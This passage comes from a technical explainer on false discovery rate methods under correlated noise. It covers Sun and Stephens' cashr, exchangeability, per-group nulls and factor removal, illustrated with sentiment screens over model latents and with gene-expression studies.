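Sun and Stephens designed a method, cashr, that replaces the fitted normal curve with a correlated-noise null and estimates the distribution of real effects at the same time. It starts from a simple description of each measurement:

Xⱼ = θⱼ + sⱼZⱼ.

For latent j, Xⱼ is the observed difference in mean activation, θⱼ is the true difference, sⱼ is the standard error and Zⱼ is the noise. In the sentiment example, X was 0.08 and s was 0.032. The method needs only X and s for each hypothesis and no information about which latents are correlated.

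cashr uses one noise density f for the whole screen, which is the derivative series from the previous section cut off after the tenth term. The coefficients W₁ to W₁₀ describe the distortion in this screen. Once they are fixed, cashr treats the noise values as independent draws from f. This relies on exchangeability, which the next section examines.

cashr models the true effects as a mixture. A share p₀ is exactly zero, and the rest come from normal distributions centred on zero, with a fixed set of standard deviations ranging from very small to very large. The method estimates the share belonging to each. This mixture can have a sharp peak and long tails, but it is always symmetric and highest at zero.

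The next step combines effects and noise into a predicted density for the observations. For simplicity, take every standard error to be 1 and consider effects with standard deviation τₖ. With r = 1/√(1 + τₖ²), the predicted density for this component is

r φ(rz) + Σ Wₗ rˡ⁺¹ φ⁽ˡ⁾(rz)/√(l!), summed over l = 1 to 10, where φ⁽ˡ⁾ is the l-th derivative of the normal density φ.

The factor rˡ weakens the distortion when the effects are large. With τₖ = 2, it reduces the second-derivative term to a fifth and the fourth-derivative term to a twenty-fifth, because widely scattered effects smooth out the fine structure of the noise. The full density m(z) is the sum of the components, each weighted by its share.

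cashr then looks for the shares and coefficients that maximise

Σ log m(zⱼ) + 10 log p₀ − Σ γₗ|Wₗ|.

The first sum is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts the observed z-scores. The term 10 log p₀ is equivalent to adding ten hypotheses known to be null. It slightly raises the null proportion, which makes the estimated false discovery rates more conservative. The last sum penalises large coefficients. The penalty weight γₗ is 20 for the second derivative and doubles with each even order, reaching 320 for the tenth, because weak correlation should make the later coefficients small.

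cashr does not penalize the odd derivatives, which produce shift and skew. Its model assumes that effects are symmetric around zero, so it attributes any asymmetry in the histogram to noise. If the real effects were mostly positive, cashr could attribute some of them to noise too, although Sun and Stephens report good results in simulations with asymmetric effects.

cashr alternates between estimating the shares and the noise coefficients until the estimates stop changing. When either set is fixed, finding the best values for the other is a convex optimisation problem, in which any local optimum is also a global optimum. The joint problem isn't convex, so the procedure may settle on a solution that isn't the best one. cashr also requires f to be non-negative on a fine grid from −10 to 10, since an arbitrary combination of derivatives could be negative. The calculation takes about six seconds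 for 10,000 hypotheses.

The local false discovery rate then follows from Bayes' rule, as in the two-groups model:

fdr(z) = p₀ f(z) / m(z).

The table below shows how much the choice of null can matter. It uses the factor example with u = 2, but 5% of the latents have real effects, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The last column uses the true noise density, which cashr tries to estimate.

| z-score | Theoretical null | Normal curve fitted to the centre | True noise density |
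|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 4.5 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 6 | below 0.001 | 0.07 | below 0.001 |

A researcher using the theoretical null would treat a z-score of 3 as probably real, although three in four latents with that score have no effect. With the fitted normal curve, the researcher would avoid that mistake but would also dismiss z-scores of 4.5, nearly all of which are real. This screen is badly distorted, and the three nulls would agree more closely in a typical one.

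### When effects and noise look alike

cashr can usually separate the two parts because correlation fills the shoulders of the histogram, while large real effects lengthen its tails. If the histogram has wide shoulders and short tails, the best fit has large noise coefficients and few large effects. If it also has long tails, the fit needs large effects to explain them.

Small effects leave no such trace. When every latent had a small real effect in the earlier example, the z-scores followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.22. The derivative series can also produce this curve almost exactly, because the curve's variance is below 2, so the same histogram could come from a screen with no effects and strongly correlated noise. The two explanations have practically the same likelihood however many latents the researcher tests. The choice between them therefore depends on the penalties,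 and the estimated null proportion depends more on the software's settings than on the latents.

Sun and Stephens suggest that information about the actual correlations could help. For instance, a small root-mean-square correlation would rule out the large coefficients that the noise explanation requires. The published version of cashr doesn't use this information.

The method also assumes that each noise value would individually follow the standard normal distribution over repeated screens. Correlation between latents doesn't violate this assumption, but hidden covariates, dependent samples and wrong standard errors do. In the earlier example where film reviews came in groups of five, the no-effect z-scores followed a normal curve with a variance of 2.2. The derivative series can't represent a normal curve that wide, so cashr would probably count some of the extra width as real effects.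 A normal empirical null would handle this case well, because the no-effect z-scores are normally distributed and the method places no limit on the width of the curve.

Sun and Stephens have no proof that cashr keeps the FDR at the chosen level. They point out that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has no such guarantee under arbitrary correlation either.

### How accurately can anyone estimate the null?

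Even without correlation, real effects limit how accurately the null can be estimated from the histogram. Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, calculated the best accuracy any method could achieve. In their model, n z-scores have independent normal noise with an unknown mean and standard deviation σ, and at most k of them (k < n/2) also have real effects. The effects can be any size, and they judge a method by its worst-case error over all patterns of effects.

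If k is at most √n, which is 100 in a screen of 10,000, the best possible error in the mean is of order σ/√n, the same as if there were no effects. For larger k, up to a quarter of n, it is roughly

σ (k/n) / √log(ek²/n),

apart from a constant factor. The relative error in the variance is roughly (k/n)/log(1 + k/√n). Both errors shrink as the screen grows, even if the share of real effects stays the same, but they shrink very slowly. With effects in 10% of latents, going from 10,000 latents to a million reduces the error in the mean by only about a quarter and the error in the variance by about half. Without effects, both would fall to a tenth of their former size.

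Small errors in the null can cause large errors in the number of false discoveries. At z = 4, raising the null's standard deviation from 1 to 1.03 increases the p-value by about 60%. Larger screens tend to need more extreme cutoffs, where p-values are even more sensitive to the standard deviation.

Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, asked when the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can perform as well with an estimated null as with the true normal null. They proved that, in large screens, a method can achieve this if the number of real effects is well below n/log n, and that no method can if the number is well above it. In the first case, it is enough to use the median of the z-scores as the null's mean and to calculate the standard deviation from the typical distance to that median.

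For 10,000 tests, n/log n is about 1,090, or 11% of the total, and for a million it is about 7%. These figures are a rough guide because the theorem doesn't specify the constants, but Roquain and Verzelen warn against relying on an estimated null when around 10% of the hypotheses have effects. Above the boundary, any method will in some screens either exceed the chosen FDR or miss discoveries it could have made with the true null. A method that controls the FDR even when effects are common must lose power in some screens where they are rare.

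Suppose all the z-scores in a screen are null and follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1.1. This curve is everywhere at least 1/1.1, or about 91%, as high as the standard normal curve. The same curve could therefore describe a second screen, in which 91% of the z-scores follow the standard normal and the other 9% have real effects that make up the difference. At z = 4, the local false discovery rate is 1 in the first screen and 0.25 in the second, and no amount of data can distinguish the two screens.

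This example isn't possible in Kotekal and Gao's model, where a real effect shifts a z-score but leaves its normal noise unchanged. The z-scores with effects then have a smooth distribution, which can't fill in the difference exactly. Roquain and Verzelen allow these z-scores to have any distribution, so their boundary is a worst case, and a particular screen may be easier.

Roquain and Verzelen propose calculating a region of nulls compatible with the histogram, given an upper limit on the number of real effects. The researcher runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with each null in the region. If the list of discoveries hardly changes, the researcher can have some confidence in it. If any of the nulls gives no discoveries, it is probably safer to report none.

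Both theories assume independent noise, but they also cover one kind of correlation. If a shared factor has the same loading on every z-score, the no-effect z-scores in a single screen follow one normal curve with a shifted mean and a smaller variance. They are independent given the factor's value, so a researcher can estimate the curve as before. Roquain and Verzelen simulated this case and found that the fitted null followed the shifted curve and removed the factor's effect. But if some loadings are 0.4 and others are −0.4, the no-effect z-scores come from two normal curves, and neither theory applies.

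### Methods that assume only a symmetric null

Some newer methods assume only that the null distribution is symmetric around zero. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (Tian, Zhao and Sun, 2025) presents SENS, a method that uses the data to create an artificial no-effect copy of each test statistic. SENS needs several measurements for each hypothesis, and its standard two-group version needs at least four in each group.

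In the sentiment screen, the researcher would randomly split both the positive and the negative reviews into halves and calculate the difference in a latent's mean activation between positive and negative reviews in each half, giving D₁ and D₂. The test statistic uses D₁ + D₂ and the copy uses D₁ − D₂, both divided by the same measure of variation. A real effect appears in both halves, so it adds up in the test statistic and cancels in the copy. If there is no effect and the noise is symmetric, reversing the sign of D₂ doesn't change its distribution, so the test statistic and its copy are interchangeable.

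SENS gives both a score that resembles a local false discovery rate and notes which of the two looks more like a real effect. For a latent with no effect, the copy wins half the time. The number of copies that win with scores beyond a cutoff therefore estimates the number of false discoveries beyond it. The method chooses the most generous cutoff at which

(1 + number of winning copies) / (number of winning test statistics) ≤ q

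and reports the winning test statistics. Because of the added 1, it can't report fewer than ten discoveries at q = 0.10 unless it reports none.

Tian and colleagues proved that SENS keeps the FDR at or below q for any number of tests. The proof doesn't require normal noise or an accurate estimate of the null, and the noise can have a different distribution for each hypothesis. Skewed measurements are a difficulty, though, because a latent's activation is zero on most texts and positive on a few, so the noise would be only approximately symmetric after averaging over many reviews.

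The proof allows some dependence between hypotheses, but not the kind that usually distorts a histogram. For a latent with no effect, the noise on different reviews must be independent and symmetric around zero given the activations of all the other latents. If text length affects thousands of latents, their activations reveal which reviews are long, which makes the noise in the remaining latent partly predictable.

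The copies don't correct for the distortion either. The test statistics contain the overall imbalance in length between positive and negative reviews, while the copies contain the difference between the imbalances in the two halves. One can be large when the other is small, so a screen with u = 2 could have widened test statistics and copies that look normal. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not resolve shifts caused by structured dependence.

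Xiang, Fithian and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null*, use the histogram's own mirror image. If no-effect scores are symmetric, there should be about as many near −3 as near 3. When real effects are mostly positive, the scores near −3 therefore indicate how many of those near 3 are false alarms. For any positive score w and histogram density f, the local false discovery rate is at most

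f(−w) / f(w).

With 20 scores near −3 and 80 near 3, the false discovery rate at 3 is no more than about 0.25. To get a smooth estimate, Xiang and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts a score's sign from its size. The fitted odds of a negative sign estimate the ratio of negative to positive scores at each size. They applied the method to a screen of 14,747 protein sites where a compound might bind. At a cutoff commonly used in the field, the estimate was 0.51, so about half the sites at the cutoff could be false discoveries.

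They also proved that a researcher can use the estimate to set a cutoff so that, as the number of tests grows, the share of false discoveries among the scores just above it stays at or below a chosen level. These scores are the weakest discoveries on the list, for which an FDR guarantee offers little protection. The bound is useful only if real effects are mostly on one side. In the sentiment screen, some latents would respond to positive reviews and others to negative ones, so the ratio could stay near 1 and the screen might report no discoveries.

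The proof requires dependence weak enough for the histogram to settle to its long-run average as the screen grows. Correlation across most of the hypotheses prevents this. The mirror image can still correct for some distortions the proof doesn't cover. If half the loadings are 0.4, half are −0.4, and u = 2, about 160 no-effect z-scores in a screen of 10,000 exceed 2.5 and about 160 fall below −2.5, so the comparison still gives the right number of false alarms. If all the loadings are 0.4, the whole histogram shifts to the right. About 318 no-effect z-scores then exceed 2.5 and only two fall below −2.5, so the mirror-image estimate would be that fewer than 1% of the 318 are false alarms, when all of them are.

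## Shared factors and the exchangeability assumption

cashr treats the noise in a screen as independent draws from one fitted density, even though its purpose is to deal with correlated noise. Sun and Stephens concede that this may seem perverse. They justify it by assuming exchangeability, which means that relabelling the hypotheses would leave the joint distribution of their noise unchanged. Suppose somebody gave a researcher the noise values of all 10,000 latents in the sentiment screen, but not which value belonged to which latent. Under exchangeability, the researcher would have no reason to match a value of 2.1 with one latent rather than another.

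### De Finetti's theorem

A bag holds two coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Somebody picks a coin without looking and tosses it repeatedly. The tosses are correlated, because a head on the first toss suggests the 90% coin and raises the chance of a second head from 50% to 82%. They are also exchangeable, because any two sequences of the same length with the same number of heads are equally likely. Once the coin is known, the tosses are independent, and a few dozen tosses are enough to identify it.

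De Finetti's theorem extends this idea to any infinite sequence of exchangeable values. Such a sequence behaves as if somebody had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every value independently from it. The histogram of a long run of values shows that distribution.

In cashr, the noise density f corresponds to the coin. Correlation between latents makes f differ from one screen to the next, but once f is known, one latent's noise gives no information about another's. A researcher can therefore estimate f from the whole histogram and then assess each latent separately.

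A real screen is finite, but 10,000 exchangeable values come close to an infinite sequence. Given the full histogram, matching values to latents is like dealing from a shuffled pack of 10,000 cards, where each card barely changes the odds for the next.

### What the researcher knows about the loadings

A shared factor doesn't break exchangeability by itself, even if its loadings are unequal. If the researcher has no information about which latents respond to review length, every latent is equally likely to have a large loading. Every latent then has the same noise density, which is an average over all the loadings.

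The assumption fails when the researcher knows, or could find out, which latents have large loadings. In the sentiment screen the researcher can find out easily, because a latent's loading is its correlation with review length among reviews of the same class. The factor's value u is the difference in average length between positive and negative reviews, divided by the standard error of that difference. If review lengths have a standard deviation of 80 words, a difference of ten words gives a u of about 2.

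Suppose that 5,000 latents have loadings of ±0.6, the other 5,000 have loadings of ±0.1, the signs are evenly mixed in both groups, and u = 2. The no-effect z-scores then have a standard deviation of 1.44 in the strongly loaded group and 1.01 in the weakly loaded group. If no latent has a real effect, about 31 strongly loaded latents and 8 weakly loaded ones score above 3. A single null for all 10,000 latents gives the right total but predicts about 19 false alarms in each group, which is too few for the strongly loaded latents and too many for the weakly loaded ones.

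Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* that the estimated total number of false discoveries can be correct under any form of dependence. If a researcher knew the exact histogram of the no-effect scores in a screen, they could calculate, for each latent, the share of no-effect scores at least as extreme as that latent's score. If 9,500 latents have no effect, their shares are exactly 1/9,500, 2/9,500 and so on up to 1, however correlated the scores are. A cutoff of 0.002 therefore admits exactly 19 false discoveries.

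The researcher would know the false discovery proportion at every cutoff and could choose the loosest one that kept it within the limit. This would control the proportion in that particular screen, not just on average. Zheng and colleagues also show that no looser cutoff would add discoveries without exceeding the limit. They conclude that modelling the dependence may be unnecessary, but their result compares only rules that apply the same cutoff to every hypothesis. A researcher who knows the loadings can do better than any of those rules.

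The table below gives the local false discovery rate when 5% of the latents in each group have real effects, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

| z-score | One null for all latents | Loadings of ±0.6 | Loadings of ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 3.5 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A strongly loaded latent with a z-score of 3.8 has a local false discovery rate of 0.28, while a weakly loaded one with a z-score of 3.5 has a rate of 0.22. Using one null for both would wrongly rank the first as the better discovery.

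The signs of the loadings matter even more. With u = 2, no-effect scores are centred on 1.2 for latents with a loading of 0.6 and on −1.2 for latents with a loading of −0.6. A score of 3 is therefore fairly ordinary for a latent in the first group (local rate 0.87) but almost certainly a real effect in the second (local rate below 0.001). The 0.82 in the table is an average over both groups.

### Local false discovery rates without exchangeability

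Xiang and colleagues define the local false discovery rate in a way that doesn't require exchangeability. Each hypothesis i has its own density fᵢ, and the rate at a score t is

Σ fᵢ(t) over the hypotheses with no effect / Σ fᵢ(t) over all the hypotheses.

One of their examples is a study that tested whether storing samples changed the abundance of each of 1,147 species of gut bacteria. Related species behave alike, so independence and exchangeability are both implausible. The rate still has a clear meaning as the probability that a hypothesis has no effect, given that some hypothesis in the study scored t.

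This meaning holds only for an analyst who doesn't know or doesn't care which hypothesis produced the score. Xiang and colleagues suggest that other analysts may do better with a smaller reference class. In the two-group example, 0.75 is right for an analyst who sees only the score of 3, but one who also sees the size of the loading should use 0.82 or 0.54.

Under strong dependence, the rate can also differ from the actual share of no-effect latents in a particular screen. The densities in the definition describe each score over repeated screens, in which every no-effect score follows the standard normal distribution. They give a rate of 0.51 at a score of 3, but in the screen with u = 2, the share of latents near 3 that have no effect is 0.75. Xiang and colleagues say the rate approximates the actual share only when there are many hypotheses and the dependence is mild. When a shared factor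 is strong, the researcher has to replace each density with the one conditional on the factor's value.

### Separate nulls for separate groups

The obvious remedy is to fit a separate null in each group. *Simultaneous inference* (Efron, 2008) examines when to do this. Its main example compares brain scans of six children with dyslexia and six without at 15,443 locations. A single Benjamini–Hochberg analysis at q = 0.10 yielded 198 significant locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses of the two halves yielded 281 in the front and none in the back.

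Efron derived a formula that links the two kinds of analysis. For a group A,

fdr_A(z) = fdr(z) × (share of no-effect scores near z that belong to A) / (share of all scores near z that belong to A).

In the two-group example, strongly loaded latents make up 80% of the no-effect scores near 3 and 72% of all scores there. Multiplying the pooled rate of 0.75 by 0.80/0.72 gives about 0.83, which matches the table apart from rounding.

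The researcher can estimate group A's share of all scores at each value directly from the data. Its share of the no-effect scores is harder to estimate, but near zero the two shares should be almost equal, because nearly all the scores there have no effect. So if the groups have the same null, group A's share of all scores should be roughly constant around zero. In the example it rises from 30% at zero to about 50% at 1, which is clear evidence that the groups have different nulls.

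Analysing groups separately doesn't weaken control of the FDR. If each group's list has an FDR of 0.10, so does the combined list, at least when the groups yield a reasonable number of scores beyond their cutoffs. The Bonferroni correction lacks this property, because splitting a screen in half and applying it at the 5% level to each half roughly doubles the chance of a false alarm.

In Efron's simulations with 1,500 z-scores, estimating the null from the histogram made the standard error of the local rate two or three times as large as with a known null, near the rate of 0.20 where decisions are made. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of hypotheses, so if a screen were split into ten equal groups, each group's errors would be about three times those of the whole screen. Even with a known null, Efron suggests having at least ten scores beyond the cutoff, which requires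 about 1,000 hypotheses if the cutoff marks the outer 1% of the histogram.

For smaller groups, Efron proposes estimating the pooled rate from the whole screen and correcting it with the formula. In his simulation of a group of 50 hypotheses among 5,000, the corrected estimate had about 1.6 times the error of the pooled rate, whereas a separate analysis of the group would be expected to have ten times the error. But this method assumes that the small group has the same null as the rest of the screen, and a shared factor breaks that assumption. The method would suit a small set of latents that might contain more real effects than the rest, but not a set with unusually large loadings on the shared factor.

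Researchers also have to choose the groups without looking at the z-scores, since otherwise they could choose groups that give the results they want. Loadings measured within each class are a fairly safe basis for grouping because, for normally distributed activations, the variation within classes is independent of the difference between class means. Latents are far from normal, so this is only approximately true for them.

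### Loadings that go with effect sizes

In the example, real effects were equally common in both groups. Suppose instead that 9% of the strongly loaded latents and 1% of the weakly loaded ones have real effects, perhaps because latents that respond to many features of a text respond to both its length and its sentiment. The local rate at a score of 3 is then 0.71 in the strongly loaded group and 0.86 in the weakly loaded one, which reverses the order in the table. The pooled rate is 0.74, almost the same as before. The researcher therefore needs to know how common real effects are in each group, as well as the loadings, to work out which group's local rate the pooled null understates.

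Morris (2008), in a *Comment* on Efron's article, raised this kind of objection to the two-groups model. The model requires every hypothesis to have the same null proportion, null density and density for real effects. Morris considered this restriction easy to overlook and more important than independence. His counterexample was one of Efron's datasets, which compared the mathematics pass rates of advantaged and disadvantaged students at 3,748 Californian high schools.

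The same gap in pass rates produces a larger z-score in a larger school. If about half the students pass, a gap 10 percentage points above the typical one gives a z-score of 1.4 with 100 students in each category and 4.2 with 900. Large schools therefore tend to be the outliers even if their gaps are no more unusual than those of small schools. Morris saw signs of this in the long tails of the histogram.

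Efron (2008), in *Rejoinder*, largely agreed. He said that the problems an investigator supplies should not always all be tested together. He thought the schools' no-effect scores might still be exchangeable, since each comes from a simple binomial calculation, but he accepted that the scores with real effects were not. The analysis could then give larger schools a higher probability of a real effect. He added that the local rate depends less on exchangeability than the FDR does, because it compares only hypotheses with similar scores.

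Neither point justifies the pooled null in the two-group example, where the no-effect scores have different distributions in the two groups and the same score has a different local rate in each. cashr avoids part of Morris's objection because it takes a separate standard error for each hypothesis and models the effects on their original scale, so it can account for differences in school size. But it still assumes that the size of an effect is unrelated to the standard error and to the noise.

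Researchers can also use prior knowledge about individual hypotheses. Efron gives a formula for adjusting the local false discovery rate when a hypothesis's prior chance of having no effect differs from the average. If that chance is 0.50 instead of the average 0.90, a local false discovery rate of 0.40 falls to 0.069. The adjustment is large, so a researcher needs good grounds for the prior chance before seeing the scores.

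### Correlation and confounding

In a single screen, a chance difference in length can produce the same histogram as the hidden formatting difference between two websites described earlier. Over repeated screens, the chance difference averages to zero, but the formatting difference is present in every screen.

Sun and Stephens call such recurring disturbances confounders. Confounders can cause errors in both cashr and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with the theoretical null. Exchangeability doesn't prevent this, because the scores are still wrong on average even if the researcher has no idea which latents respond to formatting.

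A confounder's value also grows as the researcher collects more reviews, whereas a chance factor keeps a standard deviation of 1. A confounder with a value of 2 at 500 reviews per class would reach about 6.3 at 5,000. With the loadings from the two-group example, more than 4,000 of the 5,000 strongly loaded latents would then score beyond ±3 without any real effect. A factor value of 6.3 is practically impossible by chance, so in a large screen the size of the factor can reveal a confounder.

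A second sample from the same websites can also help distinguish a confounder from a chance factor. If there is a confounder, latents with positive scores in the first screen will tend to have positive scores in the second, whereas with a chance factor the correlation between the two screens is as likely to be negative as positive. But a real effect of sentiment would repeat too, so this check can't distinguish sentiment from formatting.

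### When the factor is the effect

Sometimes the shared factor is the effect the researcher wants to find. Suppose a researcher compares two models on 200 benchmarks, and one model is better in general, which raises the z-score on every benchmark. A shift of 2 would put about half of the z-scores above 1.96. These differences are real, but almost none of them would be significant against an empirical null centred on 2.

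Centring the null on the typical gap between the models, rather than on zero, changes the question from which benchmarks the models differ on to which benchmarks depart from that gap. A z-score of 2 is then ordinary instead of a discovery, and a z-score of −1 is unusual instead of unremarkable. Someone choosing a model to use probably needs the null centred on zero, while someone investigating whether a change in training harmed a particular skill may need the one centred on the typical gap.

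Efron made this choice explicitly with the schools. Advantaged students passed more often than disadvantaged ones nearly everywhere, so he subtracted the median gap of 19.2 percentage points before calculating the z-scores. He found 75 schools with a local false discovery rate below 0.20, 30 with unusually low z-scores and 45 with unusually high ones. A school that isn't on the list may still have a large gap.

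It was unclear what the factor represented in the brain scans. Efron plotted the z-scores against distance from the back of the brain and found a wave, with most of the 198 discoveries at its crest. Both high and low scores were higher near the crest than elsewhere. The scanner might have had a bias in that region, or the children with dyslexia might really have differed from the others throughout it. Efron argued that the highest scores near the crest didn't deserve special attention in either case. When he fitted a separate null to 1,956 locations around the crest, it had a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.44, and no location was significant.

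This shows only that no single location stood out from its surroundings. The whole region could still have differed in the children with dyslexia, and if it did, the appropriate discovery would be the region. A researcher who reports departures from a fitted null should therefore also report the null's centre, because a general effect would appear only there.

### Estimating the factors and removing them

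Another approach is to remove the factor instead of fitting a null around it. Cai (2008), in another *Comment* on Efron's article, gave a reason for trying this. He observed that it becomes unclear what a null distribution means when tests are dependent. Statisticians had mainly asked whether their procedures remained valid under dependence, and he thought they should also use the dependence to find more real effects. In gene studies, for example, significant genes tend to cluster, so a gene's neighbours carry information about it.

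A shared factor is simple to remove if it has been measured. Efron notes that if researchers knew the covariates behind a distorted null, they could include them in a separate linear model for each gene. In the sentiment screen, the researcher would predict each latent's activation from sentiment and review length, then test the sentiment coefficient.

Researchers have to estimate an unmeasured factor from the data. Zheng and colleagues cite methods by Friguet and colleagues (2009) and Fan and colleagues (2012) as examples of how to do this. These methods assume that the test statistics are jointly normal. They estimate the principal components of the correlations, which are the main patterns in which the statistics vary together, and subtract them. Sun and Stephens point to related methods for handling confounders in gene studies, including one by Leek and Storey (2007). Many of these methods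 also use factor analysis.

A version with one factor shows the main steps. The model adds a real effect μᵢ to the earlier one-factor model:

zᵢ = μᵢ + bᵢu + √(1 − bᵢ²) eᵢ.

The researcher first subtracts each class's mean activation from the reviews in that class, so that the difference between positive and negative reviews can't influence the estimated factor. The largest principal component of the remaining variation gives an estimate of each latent's loading. Next, the researcher estimates u from the slope of the z-scores against the loadings:

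û = Σ bᵢzᵢ / Σ bᵢ².

The last step is to subtract the factor's contribution and rescale the rest:

adjusted zᵢ = (zᵢ − bᵢû) / √(1 − bᵢ²).

If the model is right and the estimates are accurate, the adjusted z-scores for tests with no real effect are approximately independent and standard normal, so the researcher can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with the theoretical null.

In the two-group example with known loadings and no real effects, û has a standard error of only about 0.02, because thousands of latents contribute to it. A score of 3 becomes 2.25 for a loading of 0.6 and 5.25 for a loading of −0.6, whereas under the pooled null the two scores were treated alike. Removing the factor also increases power, because it leaves less noise. A real effect of 3 in a strongly loaded latent becomes 3.75.

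The same step can remove real effects. When the effects aren't zero, the estimate û contains an extra term,

Σ bᵢμᵢ / Σ bᵢ²,

which measures how closely the effects line up with the loadings. A few real effects do little harm. If 250 strongly loaded latents have effects of 3 with the same signs as their loadings, û rises from 2 to about 2.24, and the adjusted scores of the other strongly loaded latents move by less than 0.2. But if every effect is proportional to the latent's loading, the subtraction removes the effects entirely. This would happen in the benchmark comparison if general ability were the factor. The adjusted scores would show no general difference between the models, however large it was.

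Skipping the first step, subtracting the class means, is also risky. If sentiment changes thousands of latents, it may be the largest pattern in the activations. A researcher who extracts principal components could then mistake sentiment for the unwanted factor and remove it.

Subtracting the class means preserves the sentiment effect, but it also removes the average difference in formatting between the websites, which causes the confounding. The researcher can learn from the remaining variation how strongly each latent responds to formatting (its loading), but must estimate the size of the formatting difference from the slope of the z-scores against the loadings. This works only if most latents have no sentiment effect, or if the sentiment effects are uncorrelated with the loadings.

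Including an estimated confounder in each latent's regression also raises the variance of the sentiment coefficient, by a factor of 1/(1 − r²) if the remaining noise is unchanged, where r is the confounder's correlation with the sentiment label. When r is 0.9, the standard error is about 2.3 times as large, and many real effects would no longer be significant. If the two websites have completely different formatting, r is 1 and no regression can separate formatting from sentiment.

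Control variables let the researcher avoid assuming that most effects are zero. These are hypotheses that the researcher has independent reason to believe have no effect, so any pattern in their z-scores must be noise or confounding. Sun (2020), in *Topics on Empirical Bayes Normal Means*, developed biashr, a method that compares the strength of signals in two groups of hypotheses and can also use control genes to correct for confounding. In the sentiment screen, the controls might be latents that respond only to punctuation or page layout, and the researcher would calculate û from them alone.

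The controls must respond to the factor. With 100 controls whose loadings are 0.6 or −0.6, û has a standard error of about 0.13. With loadings of 0.1 or −0.1, the standard error is about 1, as large as a typical chance factor. The controls must also have no real effect. If exclamation marks are more common in enthusiastic reviews, a punctuation latent may track sentiment, and the adjustment would then subtract part of the sentiment effect from every latent with a similar loading.

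Sun and Stephens expect that modelling the correlations accurately will give better results than cashr, but they warn that this may be impossible with small samples. The breast cancer study had only 15 arrays from which to estimate more than five million correlations. A sentiment screen with 1,000 reviews should give much better estimates of a strong factor such as length.

Zheng and colleagues found in simulations that methods which model dependence between tests can fail to control the false discovery proportion when that dependence is strong, for example when every pair of tests has the same correlation. Their own method, eFDP, doesn't estimate factors. It splits the data to obtain at least three test statistics for each hypothesis, then estimates the histogram of no-effect scores by treating these statistics as conditionally independent given whether the hypothesis has an effect. They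 use this assumption only as a working model and prove that the estimates converge under conditions that allow many kinds of dependence. eFDP could still make errors when a factor has unequal loadings. If a researcher splits the reviews into three parts, each part has its own chance difference in length, but each latent's loading is the same in all three. Strongly loaded latents would then tend to have large scores in every part, and eFDP could wrongly classify them as having real effects.

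## Performance on simulated and real gene-expression data

Most of the evidence on how well fitted nulls work comes from genetics, because statisticians developed them for gene-expression studies. Gene-expression data are also good for testing these methods, because each tissue sample yields thousands of correlated measurements. A researcher can randomly split similar samples into two groups to get z-scores with realistic correlation and no real effects, then add effects of known size and count how many of a method's discoveries are false.

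### Wide and narrow screens

Efron's 2007 article on correlation simulated screens of 3,000 z-scores, 95% of which had no real effect behind them. The root-mean-square correlation α was about 0.15, as in the breast cancer study. Efron ran the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with the theoretical null at q = 0.10. On average 9.6% of the discoveries were false, which is within the 10% target. But the share of false discoveries was 34% in the 5% of screens with the widest nulls and 3% in the 5% with the narrowest.

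Efron got a similar result a year later from 1,000 screens of 3,000 z-scores each, 10% of which had real effects. The average was 9.1%, with 29% in the widest screens and 3% in the narrowest. This time he measured width from the central part of the histogram of all the z-scores, with or without real effects, so a researcher could do the same in a real screen.

The one-factor example from earlier sections gives similar figures. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 latents have no effect, the other 1,000 have effects with a standard deviation of 2, and the loadings are 0.4 and −0.4 in equal numbers. If u = 0, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q = 0.10 reports about 155 latents, of which 5 are false discoveries (3%). If u = 2, it reports about 278, of which 76 are false (27%). The cutoff falls only from 3.17 to 2.99, but far more no-effect z-scores lie beyond it. A researcher who didn't know about the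 factor would probably prefer the second list because it is nearly twice as long.

These results don't contradict Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee, which concerns the average over repeated screens. Efron objects that a researcher has only one screen, and the width of its histogram often shows that the average is a poor guide. In the 2007 simulation, recalculating the null for each screen from the width of its histogram's centre corrected the problem.

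A fitted null makes estimates of the local false discovery rate less precise when the theoretical null is correct. In Efron's simulation, the true rate at a score of 3 was 0.12, and the typical error rose from about 8% with the theoretical null to about 25% with a fitted one. At a score of 3.5, the error rose from 10% to 38%. An error of 25% only changes 0.12 to 0.09 or 0.15, which seems tolerable compared with the errors a wrong null can cause.

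A fitted null can also help when the hypotheses don't divide into zero and nonzero effects. Efron considered a case where 90% of the effects were scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other 10% around 2.5 with the same standard deviation. No effect was exactly zero, so Efron called an effect interesting if it was at least 1.5. For a z-score of 2.5, the true probability that the effect is uninteresting is 0.43. The fitted normal null, with a standard deviation of 1.14, gives an estimate of 0.49, while the theoretical null gives 0.23.

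### Noise from real liver samples

Efron generated the noise in his simulations from a statistical model. Sun and Stephens used the liver samples described earlier, so the correlations between genes were real and did not have to be modelled. They added artificial effects to the no-effect z-scores of the 10,000 genes.

In a small demonstration, Sun and Stephens combined one fixed set of effects, 60% of them zero, with four samples of correlated noise from liver data and one sample of independent noise. They ran four programs that estimate the distribution of effects assuming independent noise. All four did reasonably well when the noise was independent. They overestimated the spread of the effects when correlation had widened the noise distribution and underestimated it when correlation had narrowed the distribution. Their estimates of the null proportion were especially poor, even when the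 distortion was hard to see in the histogram. cashr, which fits the noise and the effects together, did well on all five datasets.

The main comparison used six distributions of real effects. Three were symmetric with a single peak, as cashr assumes: a normal curve and two versions with a sharper peak and longer tails. The others were a skewed distribution, one with a flat top, and one with two peaks. For each distribution, Sun and Stephens ran 1,000 screens, divided evenly among null proportions of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. They then used each of five methods to list discoveries at an FDR of 0.10.

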